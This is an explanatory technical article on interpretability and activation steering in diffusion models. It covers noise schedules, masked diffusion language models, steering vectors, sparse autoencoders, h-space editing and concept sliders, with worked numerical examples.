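# Interpretability and activation steering in diffusion-based generative models

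## What is a diffusion model, and what do interpretability tools assume?

A diffusion model generates images, text or other output by starting from noise and removing it over many steps. Diffusion models dominate image and video generation, and some text versions now have billions of parameters. Interpretability is the study of what a neural network has learned and how it computes its output. The related practice of activation steering changes that output by altering the network's activations, the numbers it computes internally, while it runs.

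Researchers developed the main tools for interpretability and activation steering around autoregressive language models, which write one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, based on the tokens before it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes the transformers behind such models as its primary subject and lists transfer to other architectures as an open problem. Image diffusion models and diffusion language models each differ from autoregressive models in their own ways, so a tool may fail on one and work on the other.

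### Adding noise and taking it away

Training starts from a clean image x_0, which is a long list of pixel values scaled to lie between −1 and 1. A fixed procedure mixes the image with random noise. In the formulation of Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, the noisy image at timestep t is

x_t = √ᾱ_t · x_0 + √(1−ᾱ_t) · ε

where ε is a fresh draw of Gaussian noise, one number per pixel value, and ᾱ_t is a number between 1 and 0 that shrinks as t grows. At small t the image is almost intact. At the last of the 1,000 timesteps in their experiments, practically nothing of it remains. The formula jumps straight to any timestep, so nobody has to corrupt the image step by step during training.

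The network, written ε_θ(x_t, t), takes the noisy image and the timestep and outputs a guess at the noise. Its loss is the squared error ‖ε − ε_θ(x_t, t)‖², averaged over images, timesteps and noise draws. A guess at the noise is also a guess at the picture, because the formula above rearranges to

x̂_0 = (x_t − √(1−ᾱ_t) · ε_θ(x_t, t)) / √ᾱ_t

A pixel with x_0 = 0.8, noise ε = 0.4 and ᾱ_t = 0.25 has a noisy value of 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.866 × 0.4 ≈ 0.746. If the network predicts noise of 0.3 instead of 0.4, the clean estimate is (0.746 − 0.866 × 0.3) / 0.5 ≈ 0.97, so an error of 0.1 in the noise becomes an error of 0.17 in the pixel. At ᾱ_t = 0.01, the same error would shift the pixel by about 1.0, half the range from black to white. The clean estimate can therefore only be vague early in generation, when ᾱ_t is small. Ho and colleagues plotted the estimate over the course of sampling and found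 that large-scale features appear first and details last.

To generate an image, the sampler begins with pure noise and runs the timesteps backwards. Each denoising step subtracts part of the predicted noise, rescales the result and adds back a little fresh noise z:

x_{t−1} = (x_t − (1−α_t)/√(1−ᾱ_t) · ε_θ(x_t, t)) / √α_t + σ_t · z

Here α_t is the value for a single step, ᾱ_t is the product of the α values up to step t, and σ_t sets the amount of fresh noise. The network uses the same weights at every timestep, even though its job changes from laying out a composition at high noise to sharpening edges at low noise.

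A diffusion network can be trained to predict either the noise or the clean image, since given x_t each determines the other. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (Lai, Song and colleagues, 2025) also describes a flow-based view, in which the network predicts a velocity, the direction in which the sample should move on its way from noise to data. These views are mathematically equivalent, but they do not train equally well. Ho and colleagues got worse samples early in their experiments when their network predicted the clean image. The choice of target also matters for interpretability, because activations near the output of a noise-predicting network have to encode what to remove, which differs from what the picture will show.

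### The networks that denoise images

Earlier image models used a U-Net as the denoiser. A U-Net is a convolutional network, which slides small learned filters across the image. It shrinks the image in stages to a small grid, the bottleneck, and then expands it again, with shortcuts that carry fine detail from the shrinking half to the expanding half. The bottleneck activations, known as h-space, were an early target for steering. Ho and colleagues added self-attention, in which every position draws on every other, at the 16 × 16 stage. *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues, 2021) added cross-attention layers to bring in a text prompt. Each image position produces a query vector, and each prompt token produces a key and a value. The layer then computes softmax(QKᵀ/√d)·V, where d is the length of the query and key vectors, to give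 each position a weighted average of the prompt tokens' values. The prompt's encoding stays the same throughout generation while the image changes.

Rombach and colleagues also moved diffusion out of pixel space. Training the strongest pixel-based models took 150 to 1,000 days on a V100, a data-centre graphics processor, and much of that effort went into detail too fine to notice. Their method, latent diffusion, first trains an autoencoder, which consists of an encoder that compresses the image x into a smaller grid z and a decoder that turns z back into pixels. The diffusion model then adds and removes noise only in z, using the same formulas. Stable Diffusion's autoencoder turns a 256 × 256 colour image into a 32 × 32 grid with four channels, which reduces 196,608 numbers to 4,096. Nearly all large image and video generators now work in such a latent space, according to the textbook *Generative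 Models* (2026). Any image a researcher extracts from the denoiser must therefore pass through the decoder before it can be viewed.

A diffusion transformer (DiT) replaces the U-Net with a transformer, the architecture that language models use. *Scalable Diffusion Models with Transformers* (Peebles and Xie, 2022) cuts the latent grid into patches and treats each patch as a token. With 2 × 2 patches, the 32 × 32 grid becomes 256 tokens, each covering a 16 × 16 block of pixels. The tokens pass through a stack of transformer blocks, and a final linear layer converts each one into a patch of predicted noise. The model receives the timestep and class label through a mechanism called adaLN-Zero, in which a small network turns their embeddings into a scale, a shift and a gate for every dimension. The scale and shift are applied to the activations before each attention or MLP layer (an MLP is the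 part of a block that transforms each token separately), and the gate multiplies that layer's output before it is added to the running sum. At 400,000 training iterations, this design had nearly half the Fréchet Inception Distance, an error score for generated images, of a variant that appended the timestep and label as two extra tokens. *Scaling Diffusion Transformers Efficiently via μP* (2025) reports that transformers have since replaced U-Nets in advanced models. Some newer diffusion transformers, called MM-DiTs, process text and image tokens in one joint attention operation instead of using cross-attention.

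Most image generators also use classifier-free guidance, which strengthens the effect of the prompt. Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, trained one network both with and without the condition by replacing it with an empty one at random. At every denoising step the sampler then makes two predictions, one with the prompt c and one with the empty prompt ∅, and extrapolates from the empty one through the prompted one:

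ε̃ = ε_θ(x_t, ∅) + s · (ε_θ(x_t, c) − ε_θ(x_t, ∅))

This is Peebles and Xie's notation; Ho and Salimans write the strength as w = s − 1. At s = 1 the formula returns the ordinary prompted prediction. If the prompted prediction for the pixel above is 0.3, the unprompted one is 0.2, and s = 3, the guided noise is 0.5 and the clean estimate falls from 0.97 to about 0.63. Stronger guidance gives images that fit the condition better and vary less. Guidance also complicates steering, because it multiplies the shift from an activation edit by s if the edit changes only the prompted prediction, but leaves the shift unchanged if the edit changes both predictions equally. The same edit can therefore differ in effective strength between two experiments if only one of them also edits the unprompted pass.

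### Masked diffusion for text

A word cannot be slightly noisy in the way a pixel can. Some text models get round this by diffusing continuous vectors that stand for words, but the large ones mostly use masking as the noise, as *Few-Step Diffusion Language Models via Trajectory Self-Distillation* (2026) notes. At noise level t, between 0 and 1, the procedure replaces each token by a special mask symbol with probability t. At t = 0 the text is complete and at t = 1 it is all masks. (Google's DiffusionGemma is an exception: it starts each block of text from random tokens, according to a post by onusoz (2026), *How diffusion language models generate text*.)

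The network receives the partly masked text and outputs, for every masked position at once, a probability for each word in its vocabulary. Nie, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Diffusion Models*, trained their model LLaDA on the loss

L = −E[ (1/t) · Σ_{i masked} log p_θ(x_0^i | x_t) ]

where x_0^i is the true token at position i, x_t is the partly masked text, and the average runs over training texts, noise levels and random masks. A lightly masked text contributes few terms to the sum, and the weight 1/t compensates. With this weight the loss is an upper bound on the negative log-likelihood of the text, which makes the model a proper generative model. BERT, the older masked language model, trained at one fixed masking rate and came with no such guarantee. Sahoo, Gokaslan and colleagues (2024), in *Simple and Effective Masked Diffusion Language Models*, derived the same kind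 of objective and described it as a weighted average of BERT-style losses.

Suppose a model writes a four-word sentence in two steps, starting from four masked positions, □ □ □ □. In the first step, it predicts all four words, and the sampler keeps the two most confident predictions and masks the other two again, leaving "He visited □ □". In the second step, the model fills both gaps. If its training data contained "He visited New York" and "He visited Los Angeles" equally often, it gives "New" and "Los" a probability of one half each at the third position, and "York" and "Angeles" one half each at the fourth. The sampler draws the two words independently, so half the time the result is "New Angeles" or "Los York". A third step would remove the problem, because the model would predict the last word from the other three. *DiLaDiff* (2026) identifies this independence assumption as the reason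 masked diffusion models do not achieve in practice the fast parallel generation that is possible in theory.

In the same example, if the true sentence is "He visited New York", t is 0.5, and the last two words are masked, the loss is (1/0.5) × (ln 2 + ln 2) ≈ 2.77.

LLaDA showed that the method scales. Its larger version has 8 billion parameters and was trained on 2.3 trillion tokens. It scored 65.9 on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice knowledge test, against 65.4 for Meta's autoregressive LLaMA3 8B. On BBH, a set of harder reasoning tasks, it scored 49.8 against LLaMA3's 57.6. *Improved Large Language Diffusion Models* (2026) introduced iLLaDA, a successor of the same size that scores better on average than both LLaDA and Dream, a diffusion model fine-tuned from an autoregressive one.

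### Four tools from language models

Most of these tools rely on what Barez and colleagues call the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that a concept corresponds to a direction in activation space. Under this hypothesis, adding the direction to an activation strengthens the concept, and projecting the activation onto the direction measures how strongly the concept is present. The survey treats the hypothesis as a useful approximation with known counterexamples.

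A steering vector is such a direction, usually obtained by subtraction. A researcher collects activations h at one layer for a set P of inputs that show some property and a set N of inputs that lack it, and takes the difference of the means:

v = (1/|P|) Σ_{x∈P} h(x) − (1/|N|) Σ_{x∈N} h(x)

During generation, h + αv replaces h, where α sets the strength. Nina Panickssery and colleagues applied this method to Meta's Llama 2 in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (2023). If polite texts have the two-dimensional activations (3, 1) and (5, 1), and rude texts have (1, 1) and (1, 3), the means are (4, 1) and (1, 2), and subtracting the second from the first gives v = (3, −1). This vector includes every average difference between the two sets, including unwanted ones. If the second coordinate tracks sentence length, for example, adding v changes length as well as politeness.

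A probe is a small classifier or regressor that predicts a property from activations. In the simplest case it computes σ(w·h + b), where h is the activation vector, w and b are learned from labelled examples, and the sigmoid function σ converts the result into a probability. Early studies tested whether a probe could recover syntactic categories, semantic roles or sentence length from a given layer. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but determining whether the network uses it requires an intervention.

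A sparse autoencoder (SAE) looks for directions without labels. The motive is superposition, the hypothesis that a network packs more concepts into its activations than they have dimensions, so that single neurons respond to several unrelated things. The SAE expands an activation h into a longer list of feature strengths f and then rebuilds it. In the version that Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *DLM-Scope*, set out for language models, the encoder, decoder and loss are

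f = ReLU(W_E·h + b_E)

ĥ = W_D·f + b_D

L = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ‖f‖₁

ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. The first term of the loss penalizes reconstruction error, and the second, the sum of the feature strengths, pushes most of them to zero. The weight λ sets the balance between the two terms. Each column of W_D is one feature's direction, and adding that column to an activation steers the model towards the feature. Many recent SAEs, including those Wang and colleagues trained with about 16,000 features per layer, enforce sparsity directly by keeping only the K largest feature strengths.

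The logit lens skips the remaining layers of the network and applies the model's own output layer directly to an intermediate activation h. It computes softmax(W_U·norm(h)), where W_U is the matrix that normally turns the last activation into a score for each vocabulary word. This shows which words already score highest at that depth. The blogger nostalgebraist introduced the method in 2020. *Distributed Interpretability and Control for Large Language Models* (2026) describes its known weakness, basis drift, in which earlier layers encode information in somewhat different coordinates from those the output layer uses, distorting the results. A later variant, the tuned lens, learns a linear correction for each layer.

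### What the tools take for granted

These methods depend on four conditions that researchers rarely have to state when they study autoregressive transformers. The families of diffusion models meet these conditions to different degrees.

| Condition | U-Net image model | Image diffusion transformer | Masked diffusion language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| One forward pass per token | Fails | Fails | Fails |
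| Causal attention | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Residual stream with a stable meaning | Fails: the grid changes size between stages | Holds in part: the timestep rescales each layer's input and output | Holds in part: a position changes from masked to filled |
| Output layer that gives words | Fails: it gives noise or velocity | Fails: it gives patches of noise or velocity | Holds |

An autoregressive model runs one forward pass for each new token and computes the activation at a given layer and position only once, so a researcher can average, probe or edit "the activation of this word at layer 14". A diffusion model recomputes every position at every denoising step. Peebles and Xie generated their evaluation images with 250 steps, so each patch has 250 activations at layer 14, or 500 with guidance. Researchers have to choose which steps to collect from and which to steer, and a vector added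 at every step acts again on an output it has already changed. A strength α that works for an autoregressive language model is no guide to the right strength for a diffusion model. Wang and colleagues point out that, for diffusion language models, researchers also have to choose whether to train an SAE on the masked positions or the visible ones.

With causal attention, each token draws only on the tokens before it, so an activation summarises the text so far and an edit at one position can affect only later positions. LLaDA and image models do not have this restriction, and image patches have no natural order. In these models, an edit at one position can affect every other position within the same pass, so editing the end of a sentence can affect its beginning. This makes it harder to establish where in the text or image a piece of information originated.

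The residual stream after layer ℓ of a transformer is the sum of the input embedding and the outputs of all attention and MLP layers up to that point. Because all layers share one space, a direction found at one depth often means something similar a few layers later, although basis drift shows that this is only approximate even in language models. A U-Net has no single residual stream. Its activations change resolution and number of channels from stage to stage, so a vector from the bottleneck has the wrong dimensions for the layers outside it. A diffusion transformer does have a residual stream, but adaLN uses the timestep to rescale each layer's input from the stream and its output to it, so the same steering vector may have a strong effect at one step and little effect at another. In a masked diffusion language model, activations change between steps because the text changes, and Sahoo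 and colleagues found that their network did not need the timestep as an input. While a position is masked, its activation can only encode a guess from context, but a few steps later the position holds a known word.

The logit lens depends most directly on the last condition. In an image model, the output layer predicts noise or velocity, so applying it to a middle layer of a diffusion transformer yields a patch of noise in the compressed latent space. A researcher can convert that into a clean estimate and decode it into pixels, but the result is a blurry picture to interpret rather than a ranked list of words. In a U-Net, most intermediate activations have the wrong shape for the output layer. Diffusion language models still output scores over a vocabulary, so the lens needs only a small change in interpretation. In LLaDA, the scores at a masked position are for the word at that position,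 whereas in an autoregressive model they are for the next word.

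## Do directions inside an image denoiser carry meaning?

Activation steering needs a layer where adding a vector changes the picture in a predictable way. In a U-Net, the bottleneck is such a layer. Kwon, Jeong and Uh (2022), in *Diffusion Models Already Have a Semantic Latent Space*, found that adding the right vector there makes a photographed face smile or look younger, without changing the network's weights. They named the bottleneck activations h-space. There is good evidence that directions in h-space have effects people can name in models of faces. There is much less evidence for more varied pictures, and researchers disagree about whether the space as a whole is "semantic".

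The idea came from generative adversarial networks (GANs), an earlier kind of image generator that turns an input vector into an image in a single pass. Researchers had learned to change a face's age or expression by moving that vector in a particular direction. Kwon and colleagues note that optimising a diffusion model's starting noise, the obvious substitute for that vector, towards a text description distorts the image or changes the wrong thing.

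### The asymmetric reverse process

Kwon and colleagues worked with DDIM, a sampler that can leave out the fresh noise at each step. Without that randomness, the sampler can also run in reverse, from a real photograph to starting noise that reproduces it almost exactly, which makes real photographs editable. Each denoising step adds two terms:

x_{t−1} = √ᾱ_{t−1} · P_t + D_t

D_t = √(1−ᾱ_{t−1}) · ε_θ(x_t)

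P_t is the clean estimate x̂_0 defined earlier. D_t points towards the noisy image and adds back enough of the predicted noise for the next step.

If an edit shifts the predicted noise by Δε, P_t and D_t move in opposite directions. Kwon and colleagues proved that the two changes nearly cancel within a step:

Δx_{t−1} = (√(1−ᾱ_{t−1}) − √(1−ᾱ_t)/√α_t) · Δε

With ᾱ_t = 0.25 and α_t = 0.99, the bracket is about 0.865 − 0.870, or −0.006. A shift of 0.1 in the predicted noise moves the next image by 0.0006. Applying the same shift only in P_t would move it by 0.087, about 150 times as far.

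Their solution, the asymmetric reverse process or Asyrp, edits P_t and leaves D_t alone:

x_{t−1} = √ᾱ_{t−1} · P_t(ε_θ(x_t | Δh_t)) + D_t(ε_θ(x_t))

Here ε_θ(x_t | Δh_t) is the network's prediction when the vector Δh_t is added to the bottleneck. The sampler has to run the U-Net twice per step, once with the edit and once without.

In *Discovering Interpretable Directions in the Semantic Latent Space of Diffusion Models*, Haas, Huberman-Spiegelglas and colleagues (2023) obtained clear edits without the asymmetry, by shifting both terms. Asyrp made the edits stronger, but shifting both terms with a larger multiple of the same vector gave very similar pictures with half the computation. This is consistent with the proof, which concerns one small step, because small remainders can add up over many steps. The remainders also grow when the sampler takes fewer, larger steps. If one jump covers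 20 timesteps with α_t fixed at 0.99, the bracket in the example grows from −0.006 to about −0.12.

### Training the shift

To find a vector for "smiling", Kwon and colleagues used CLIP, a model that maps images and texts into a shared space where matching pairs lie close together. They gave it a source text, "face", and a target text, "smiling face", and minimised

L = λ_CLIP · (1 − cos(ΔI, ΔT)) + λ_recon · |P_edit − P_source|

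ΔT is the difference between the CLIP vectors of the two texts, and ΔI is the difference between the CLIP vectors of the edited and original clean estimates. The first term rewards an image change that points the same way as the text change. The second term penalises pixel changes, which makes the edit less likely to replace the whole face.

Optimising a separate vector for every timestep was slow and hard to tune, so they trained a small network to compute Δh_t from the current bottleneck activation and the timestep. Training used 1,000 images and took about 20 minutes on three graphics cards. Most of their published edits therefore use a shift that depends on the image, which is a looser form of steering than adding one fixed vector.

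The edit runs only early in generation, when the composition takes shape. For a smile it covers timesteps 1,000 down to 513, and for a self-portrait in the style of Frida Kahlo it continues to 321. Kwon and colleagues also trained shifts at the other layers of the U-Net. Shifts at the first six layers caused hardly any visible change, and those just before and after the bottleneck worked but were difficult to tune. Shifts at later layers caused severe artefacts.

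Eighty participants compared Asyrp with DiffusionCLIP, which fine-tunes the entire model for each attribute, by judging 40 sets of images. Overall, they preferred Asyrp in 95% of comparisons for ordinary facial attributes, 77% for churches, and 63% for faces turned into something absent from the training data, such as a Pixar character.

### Four claimed properties

Kwon and colleagues claimed that h-space has four properties that make it suitable for editing.

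- **Homogeneity** means that the same shift has the same effect on different images. They optimised a smile vector on one face and added it to others, which also smiled. A shift optimised directly on the predicted noise distorted the other faces. Averaging the bottleneck shifts from 20 images gave almost the same edits as using each image's own shift.
- **Linearity** means that scaling a shift scales the change, and adding shifts combines their effects. Multiplying the smile shift by a negative number reduced the smile, although training had never included negative values. Adding the shifts for "young" and "sad" produced a younger, sadder face.
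- **Robustness** means that moving through the space does not ruin the image. Random vectors as long as the smile shift left faces realistic and only slightly changed, while the equivalent test on the predicted noise severely distorted them.
- **Consistency across timesteps** means that roughly the same vector works at every step. Replacing the separate shifts with their average over the editing interval gave similar pictures, with occasional small differences in details such as hair.

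The evidence for these properties is mainly example pictures, with no count of how often edits fail. Later experiments also narrowed two of the claims. Haas and colleagues added random vectors to h-space and found that small ones changed the image little but larger ones quickly degraded it, so the robustness holds only for small shifts. Kwon and colleagues themselves found that the shift for each timestep differs more from the average shift as generation proceeds. They suspected that consistency weakens near the end, which matters most for large edits that have to run longer.

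### Finding directions without a text prompt

Haas and colleagues studied a face model whose bottleneck has 512 channels on an 8 × 8 grid. They treated the bottleneck activations from all T timesteps as one object of size T × 512 × 8 × 8. Each timestep contributes 32,768 numbers, a sixth of the 196,608 in the 256 × 256 colour image. With 50 timesteps, h-space contains about 1.6 million numbers, more than the image itself.

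The U-Net's bottleneck activations do not fully describe the image. When Haas and colleagues swapped the bottleneck activations of two generated faces and kept the noise fixed, high-level properties such as gender switched between the images, but the backgrounds did not. The U-Net's skip connections carry information around the bottleneck.

The difference-of-means method from language models also works in image denoisers when labelled examples are available. A smile direction in h-space stabilized after a few labelled examples, while a comparable direction in the starting noise needed more than 200. Haas and colleagues also proposed two methods that need no labels.

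Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions along which a set of data varies most. In one study, researchers generated many random faces, saved the bottleneck activations, and ran PCA separately at each timestep. Each editing direction consists of the components with the same rank, such as the second component from each timestep. Several leading directions changed pose, gender or age, and one changed the smile. PCA mostly found broad differences between faces and missed local changes such as closing the eyes.

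For local changes they used the Jacobian, the matrix of partial derivatives that describes how a small change in the bottleneck changes the predicted noise:

J_t = ∂ε_θ(x_t, h_t)/∂h_t = U_t Σ_t V_tᵀ

The right-hand side is the singular value decomposition of the Jacobian J_t. The columns of V_t with the largest singular values are the directions in h-space that change the prediction most. For this face model, J_t would have about 6.4 billion entries, so the method never builds it. Instead, it repeatedly multiplies random vectors by J_tᵀJ_t, using automatic differentiation, until they converge to the leading directions. Some of the resulting directions opened the mouth, closed the eyes or raised the eyebrows. Although each calculation used one image, the directions had similar effects on other faces. Restricting the Jacobian to a masked region, such as the eyes, finds directions that mainly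 affect that region.

These methods do not label the directions they find. *SCALEX* (2025) points out that someone still has to inspect the edited pictures and decide what each direction means, which makes large studies impractical.

A direction with a clear name can also change other things. Haas and colleagues used CLIP to score 100 edited faces for five attributes and repeated the experiment ten times. They then removed the overlap between directions by projection. For two directions v₁ and v₂, the corrected direction is

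v₁ − (⟨v₁, v₂⟩/‖v₂‖²) · v₂

In the earlier politeness example, removing the length direction (0, 1) from (3, −1) leaves (3, 0). The table shows how much each edit changed the scores for its intended attribute and for gender.

| Direction | Intended attribute, before projection | Intended attribute, after | Gender, before projection | Gender, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smile | 0.26 | 0.24 | 0.31 | 0.09 |
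| Glasses | 0.32 | 0.38 | 0.66 | 0.07 |
| Age | 0.74 | 0.59 | 0.66 | 0.16 |
| Hat | 0.41 | 0.44 | 0.66 | 0.02 |

Before projection, the directions for smiles, glasses and hats each changed the gender score more than the score for their own attribute. Projection removed most of this effect, though the corrected glasses direction still changed the hat score by 0.36. The original glasses direction therefore encodes glasses together with whatever accompanies them in the training photographs.

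### Measuring the shape of the space

Park, Kwon and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Latent Space of Diffusion Models*, used Riemannian geometry, which measures distance in curved spaces by giving each point its own rule for the length of a small step. Their rule, called a pullback metric, measures a change v in the noisy image by how far it moves the bottleneck activation:

‖v‖² = vᵀJᵀJv, where J = ∂h_t/∂x_t

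If one small change to the noisy image moves the bottleneck by 2 and another of the same size moves it by 0.1, the first counts as 20 times as long. Park and colleagues used the longest directions as edits, applying them to the noisy image at a single timestep, with no training. Edits at the start of generation changed coarse attributes such as age or species, and edits at 60% of the maximum timestep changed details such as expression or the colour of a nose. Some attributes remained entangled here too. A beard edit turned a woman into a man, which they attributed to the data having few bearded women.

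They also compared the leading directions of different images by calculating the angles between the subspaces those directions span. Across 15 samples, the subspaces were most similar at the start of generation and became less similar later. So a direction copied from one image to another worked well at the start but poorly at the 60% mark. Subspaces from different timesteps were similar in a model trained on the face dataset CelebA-HQ, but much less so in one trained on ImageNet, which covers a thousand kinds of object. This is stronger evidence than a gallery of successful edits because the angles indicate when a shared direction should work.

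### Is h-space semantic?

Much of the best evidence comes from face datasets in which every photograph has the same framing. An h-space vector has a value for each cell of an 8 × 8 grid, so a "smile" vector can act on the cells where the mouth always appears. Churches and bedrooms have no fixed layout, which may be why Haas and colleagues found their unsupervised directions harder to interpret in models of those scenes. Kwon and colleagues edited ImageNet pictures, but the images did not group cleanly by class in h-space. A single orange, a pile of oranges and a sliced orange had different representations, and the researchers had to collect similar images before they could learn a direction. *FluxSpace* (2024) also describes the use of such directions on large-scale models as limited.

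Schaerf (2024) raises another difficulty in *Reflections on Disentanglement and the Latent Space*, arguing that a diffusion model has a separate latent space at every timestep, whereas a GAN has one. Yang, Yu and colleagues (2025) provide supporting evidence in *Unleashing the Potential of the Semantic Latent Space in Diffusion Models*. They added different amounts of noise to matching hazy and clear photographs and compared their bottleneck activations. At low noise, the two versions of a scene lay close together. At higher noise, the activations grouped by whether the photograph was hazy, and near the maximum they had no visible pattern. However, *Through Van Gogh's Eyes* (2026) reports that the activations of different artists' pictures stay in separate clusters at all four timesteps it shows.

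These findings are compatible with Kwon's consistency claim if that claim is about the effect of a shift. *Decoding Diffusion* (Zeng, Chen and Wong, 2024) distinguishes carefully trained vectors, which can keep working across timesteps, from activations sampled directly from the model, which are noisy and inconsistent. A probe trained on raw activations at one timestep may therefore fail at another, even where a steering vector works at both.

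A stricter test of meaning is whether similar colours have similar directions, as they would if the space reflected human perception. In *ColorwAI*, Schaerf, Alfarano and Postma (2024) trained a GAN (StyleGAN) and a diffusion model on museum textiles and found directions for 19 main colours. StyleGAN's space matched human notions of colour best. Schaerf concludes that the diffusion model's space lacks this property and may not be organised semantically, but calls the research very preliminary. One possible reason is that diffusion models have much larger spaces. A typical Stable Diffusion bottleneck has 81,920 dimensions (1,280 × 8 × 8), compared with 512 for StyleGAN.

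A direction for blue can turn a fabric blue even if it is no closer to the direction for purple than to the one for yellow. The colour result therefore counts against treating distances in h-space as distances in meaning, but not against the editing results. Distances do carry some information in a text-conditioned model. Zeng and colleagues compared activations for descriptions of professions with and without words for gender. For pilots, adding female words moved the activation 0.047 further in cosine distance than adding male words did, and only 1.67% of images from the neutral prompts looked female. For teachers, the difference was close to zero, and 58% of the images looked female. A larger difference did not always mean fewer female-looking images. The difference was larger for doctors than for lawyers, yet 45% of the doctors looked female, compared with 25% of the lawyers.

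On this evidence, h-space contains usable directions, especially for aligned faces, but is not a general map of visual concepts.

### After the U-Net

The founding results date from 2022 and 2023, when U-Nets were the standard denoisers. Kwon's group later combined the bottleneck features of two images to put the content of one into the other (Jeong, Kwon and Uh, 2024, *Training-free Content Injection using h-space in Diffusion Models*). *Enabling Local Editing in Diffusion Models by Joint and Individual Component Analysis* (2024) separated Jacobian directions that affect the whole image from those specific to one region. *Self-Attention Decomposition For Training Free Diffusion Editing* (2025) derived directions from the model's weights, which avoids sampling many images. *FLUID* (2025) uses h-space to replace the identity of a face in a photograph, and *GeoNaviDiff* (2026) builds on the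 asymmetric process. Other researchers have trained sparse autoencoders on U-Net activations. One such paper, *CASL* (2026), uses Asyrp as a baseline.

Diffusion transformers have no direct counterpart to h-space. A U-Net's small bottleneck can hold mostly high-level content because fine detail bypasses it. A diffusion transformer, as *Generative Models* describes, keeps the number of tokens and their dimensions the same through every layer. No layer compresses the image more than the others, and the residual stream has to carry both coarse content and fine detail at every depth. Researchers therefore have to find a suitable layer by experiment.

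Park and colleagues' method assumes that straight-line distance is meaningful in the feature space, and they left open whether this holds for transformers. *The Spacetime of Diffusion Models* (2025) avoids the assumption by defining distance through the denoiser's inputs and outputs, so its geometry does not require a bottleneck. *FluxSpace* (December 2024) proposed an editing method based on semantic directions for flow-matching transformers, the velocity-predicting family that includes Flux, and reported that no such method yet existed.

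## How do concept sliders turn one attribute up or down?

A concept slider is a small change to an image model's weights that makes one attribute, such as age, stronger or weaker. *Concept Sliders* (Gandikota, Materzyńska et al., 2023) introduced the method on Stable Diffusion 1.4 and its larger successor, Stable Diffusion XL (SDXL). Researchers have also trained sliders for diffusion transformers, since a slider, unlike an h-space edit, does not need a bottleneck.

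### Training a slider

A slider uses low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original weight matrix W₀ alone and adds the product of two thin matrices:

W = W₀ + α·BA

A 1,280 × 1,280 matrix holds about 1.6 million numbers. At rank 4, B has four columns and A has four rows, so training adjusts only 10,240 numbers. *CASL* used rank 4 and 1,000 training iterations for its Concept Sliders baseline.

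To build an age slider, a researcher picks a target concept c_t ("person"), a positive prompt c₊ ("old person") and a negative prompt c₋ ("young person"). The original model makes a noise prediction for each, and the training target combines them:

ε_target = ε_θ(x_t, c_t) + η · (ε_θ(x_t, c₊) − ε_θ(x_t, c₋))

Training adjusts A and B until the model with the slider, given only the prompt "person", predicts ε_target. If the three predictions for one latent value are 0.30, 0.35 and 0.25, and η = 2, the target is 0.30 + 2 × (0.35 − 0.25) = 0.50.

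The target comes from Bayes' rule. Training aims to multiply the probability of each image X by (P(c₊|X)/P(c₋|X))^η, which favours images that look old over images that look young. Since P(c|X) = P(X|c)·P(c)/P(X), the P(X) terms cancel in the ratio. The gradient of the ratio's logarithm is then the difference between ∇log P(X|c₊) and ∇log P(X|c₋), and a diffusion model's noise prediction estimates each of these gradients up to a scale factor. The formula has the same form as classifier-free guidance, but the slider builds the shift into the weights, so generation needs no extra passes.

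A single pair of prompts often changes more than the intended attribute. Gandikota and colleagues therefore summed the differences over several pairs, each holding another attribute constant. For example, they used one pair of "old" and "young" prompts for each race. Both prompts in a pair specify the same race, so race should mostly cancel in the subtraction.

At inference, α sets the slider's strength and can be changed without retraining. With an age slider, raising α makes the person older, and a negative value makes them younger. The sampler usually runs the original model for the first steps and then switches the slider on, which preserves the composition but weakens the edit. Gandikota and colleagues found the best balance between composition and edit strength when they switched it on between timesteps 850 and 750 out of 1,000.

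### Image pairs and combinations

Some attributes are hard to put into words. For these, the researcher supplies pairs of images, x^A before the change and x^B after it, and trains one LoRA in both directions:

L = ‖ε_θ₋(x_t^A, t) − ε‖² + ‖ε_θ₊(x_t^B, t) − ε‖²

Here θ₋ is the model with the slider turned negative, θ₊ is the model with it turned positive, and ε is the noise added to the image. An eye-size slider trained this way increased the average eye area 2.75-fold. Gandikota and colleagues also made image pairs by scaling single neurons in StyleGAN, including one that controls the distance between the eyes. Sliders trained on these pairs reproduced the changes in Stable Diffusion.

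Several sliders can be used at once because their weight changes can be added together. Gandikota and colleagues combined as many as 50, but their evidence is a set of example pictures. In *Measured Sliders*, Chen, Wei and Yin (2026) tested combinations of their own sliders for brightness, saturation, warmth, contrast and tint. Every requested attribute changed in the right direction in 96.7% of pairs and 86.1% of triples. When they also required a large enough change, limited side effects and a similar-looking picture, only 45.2% of pairs and 15.1% of triples passed.

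### How cleanly does a slider change one attribute?

Gandikota and colleagues tested age edits on 2,500 images with three measures. The change in CLIP score measures how much better the image matches a description of the edit. LPIPS measures how different the edited image looks from the original, so lower is better. Interference is the share of images in which the person's apparent race or gender changed.

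| Method | Change in CLIP score | LPIPS | Interference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept slider | 3.93 | 0.06 | 0.10 |
| Slider without the preserved concepts | 3.39 | 0.17 | 0.36 |
| Slider without the low-rank limit | 3.18 | 0.23 | 0.19 |
| Prompt-to-Prompt (edits cross-attention) | 1.10 | 0.15 | 0.33 |
| Adding prompts during generation | 3.14 | 0.13 | 0.38 |

Both parts of the method help, but the person's race or gender still changed in one picture in ten. In a separate user study, raters found distorted hands in 62% of ordinary SDXL images and in 22% of images made with a "fix hands" slider.

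Later tests by other groups were less favourable. Chen and colleagues measured lighting direction as the difference in average brightness between the right and left halves of the picture. They set each slider to five strengths on 553 prompts and counted how often the lighting changed in the right order. Concept Sliders on SDXL did so in 33.5% of cases, compared with 98.9% for sliders trained directly on the brightness measurement. Lighting direction favours Chen and colleagues' method, since "lit from the left" is hard to capture with opposing prompts. But Concept Sliders also did poorly on the five ordinary attributes above, where the largest unwanted change was on average bigger than the intended one.

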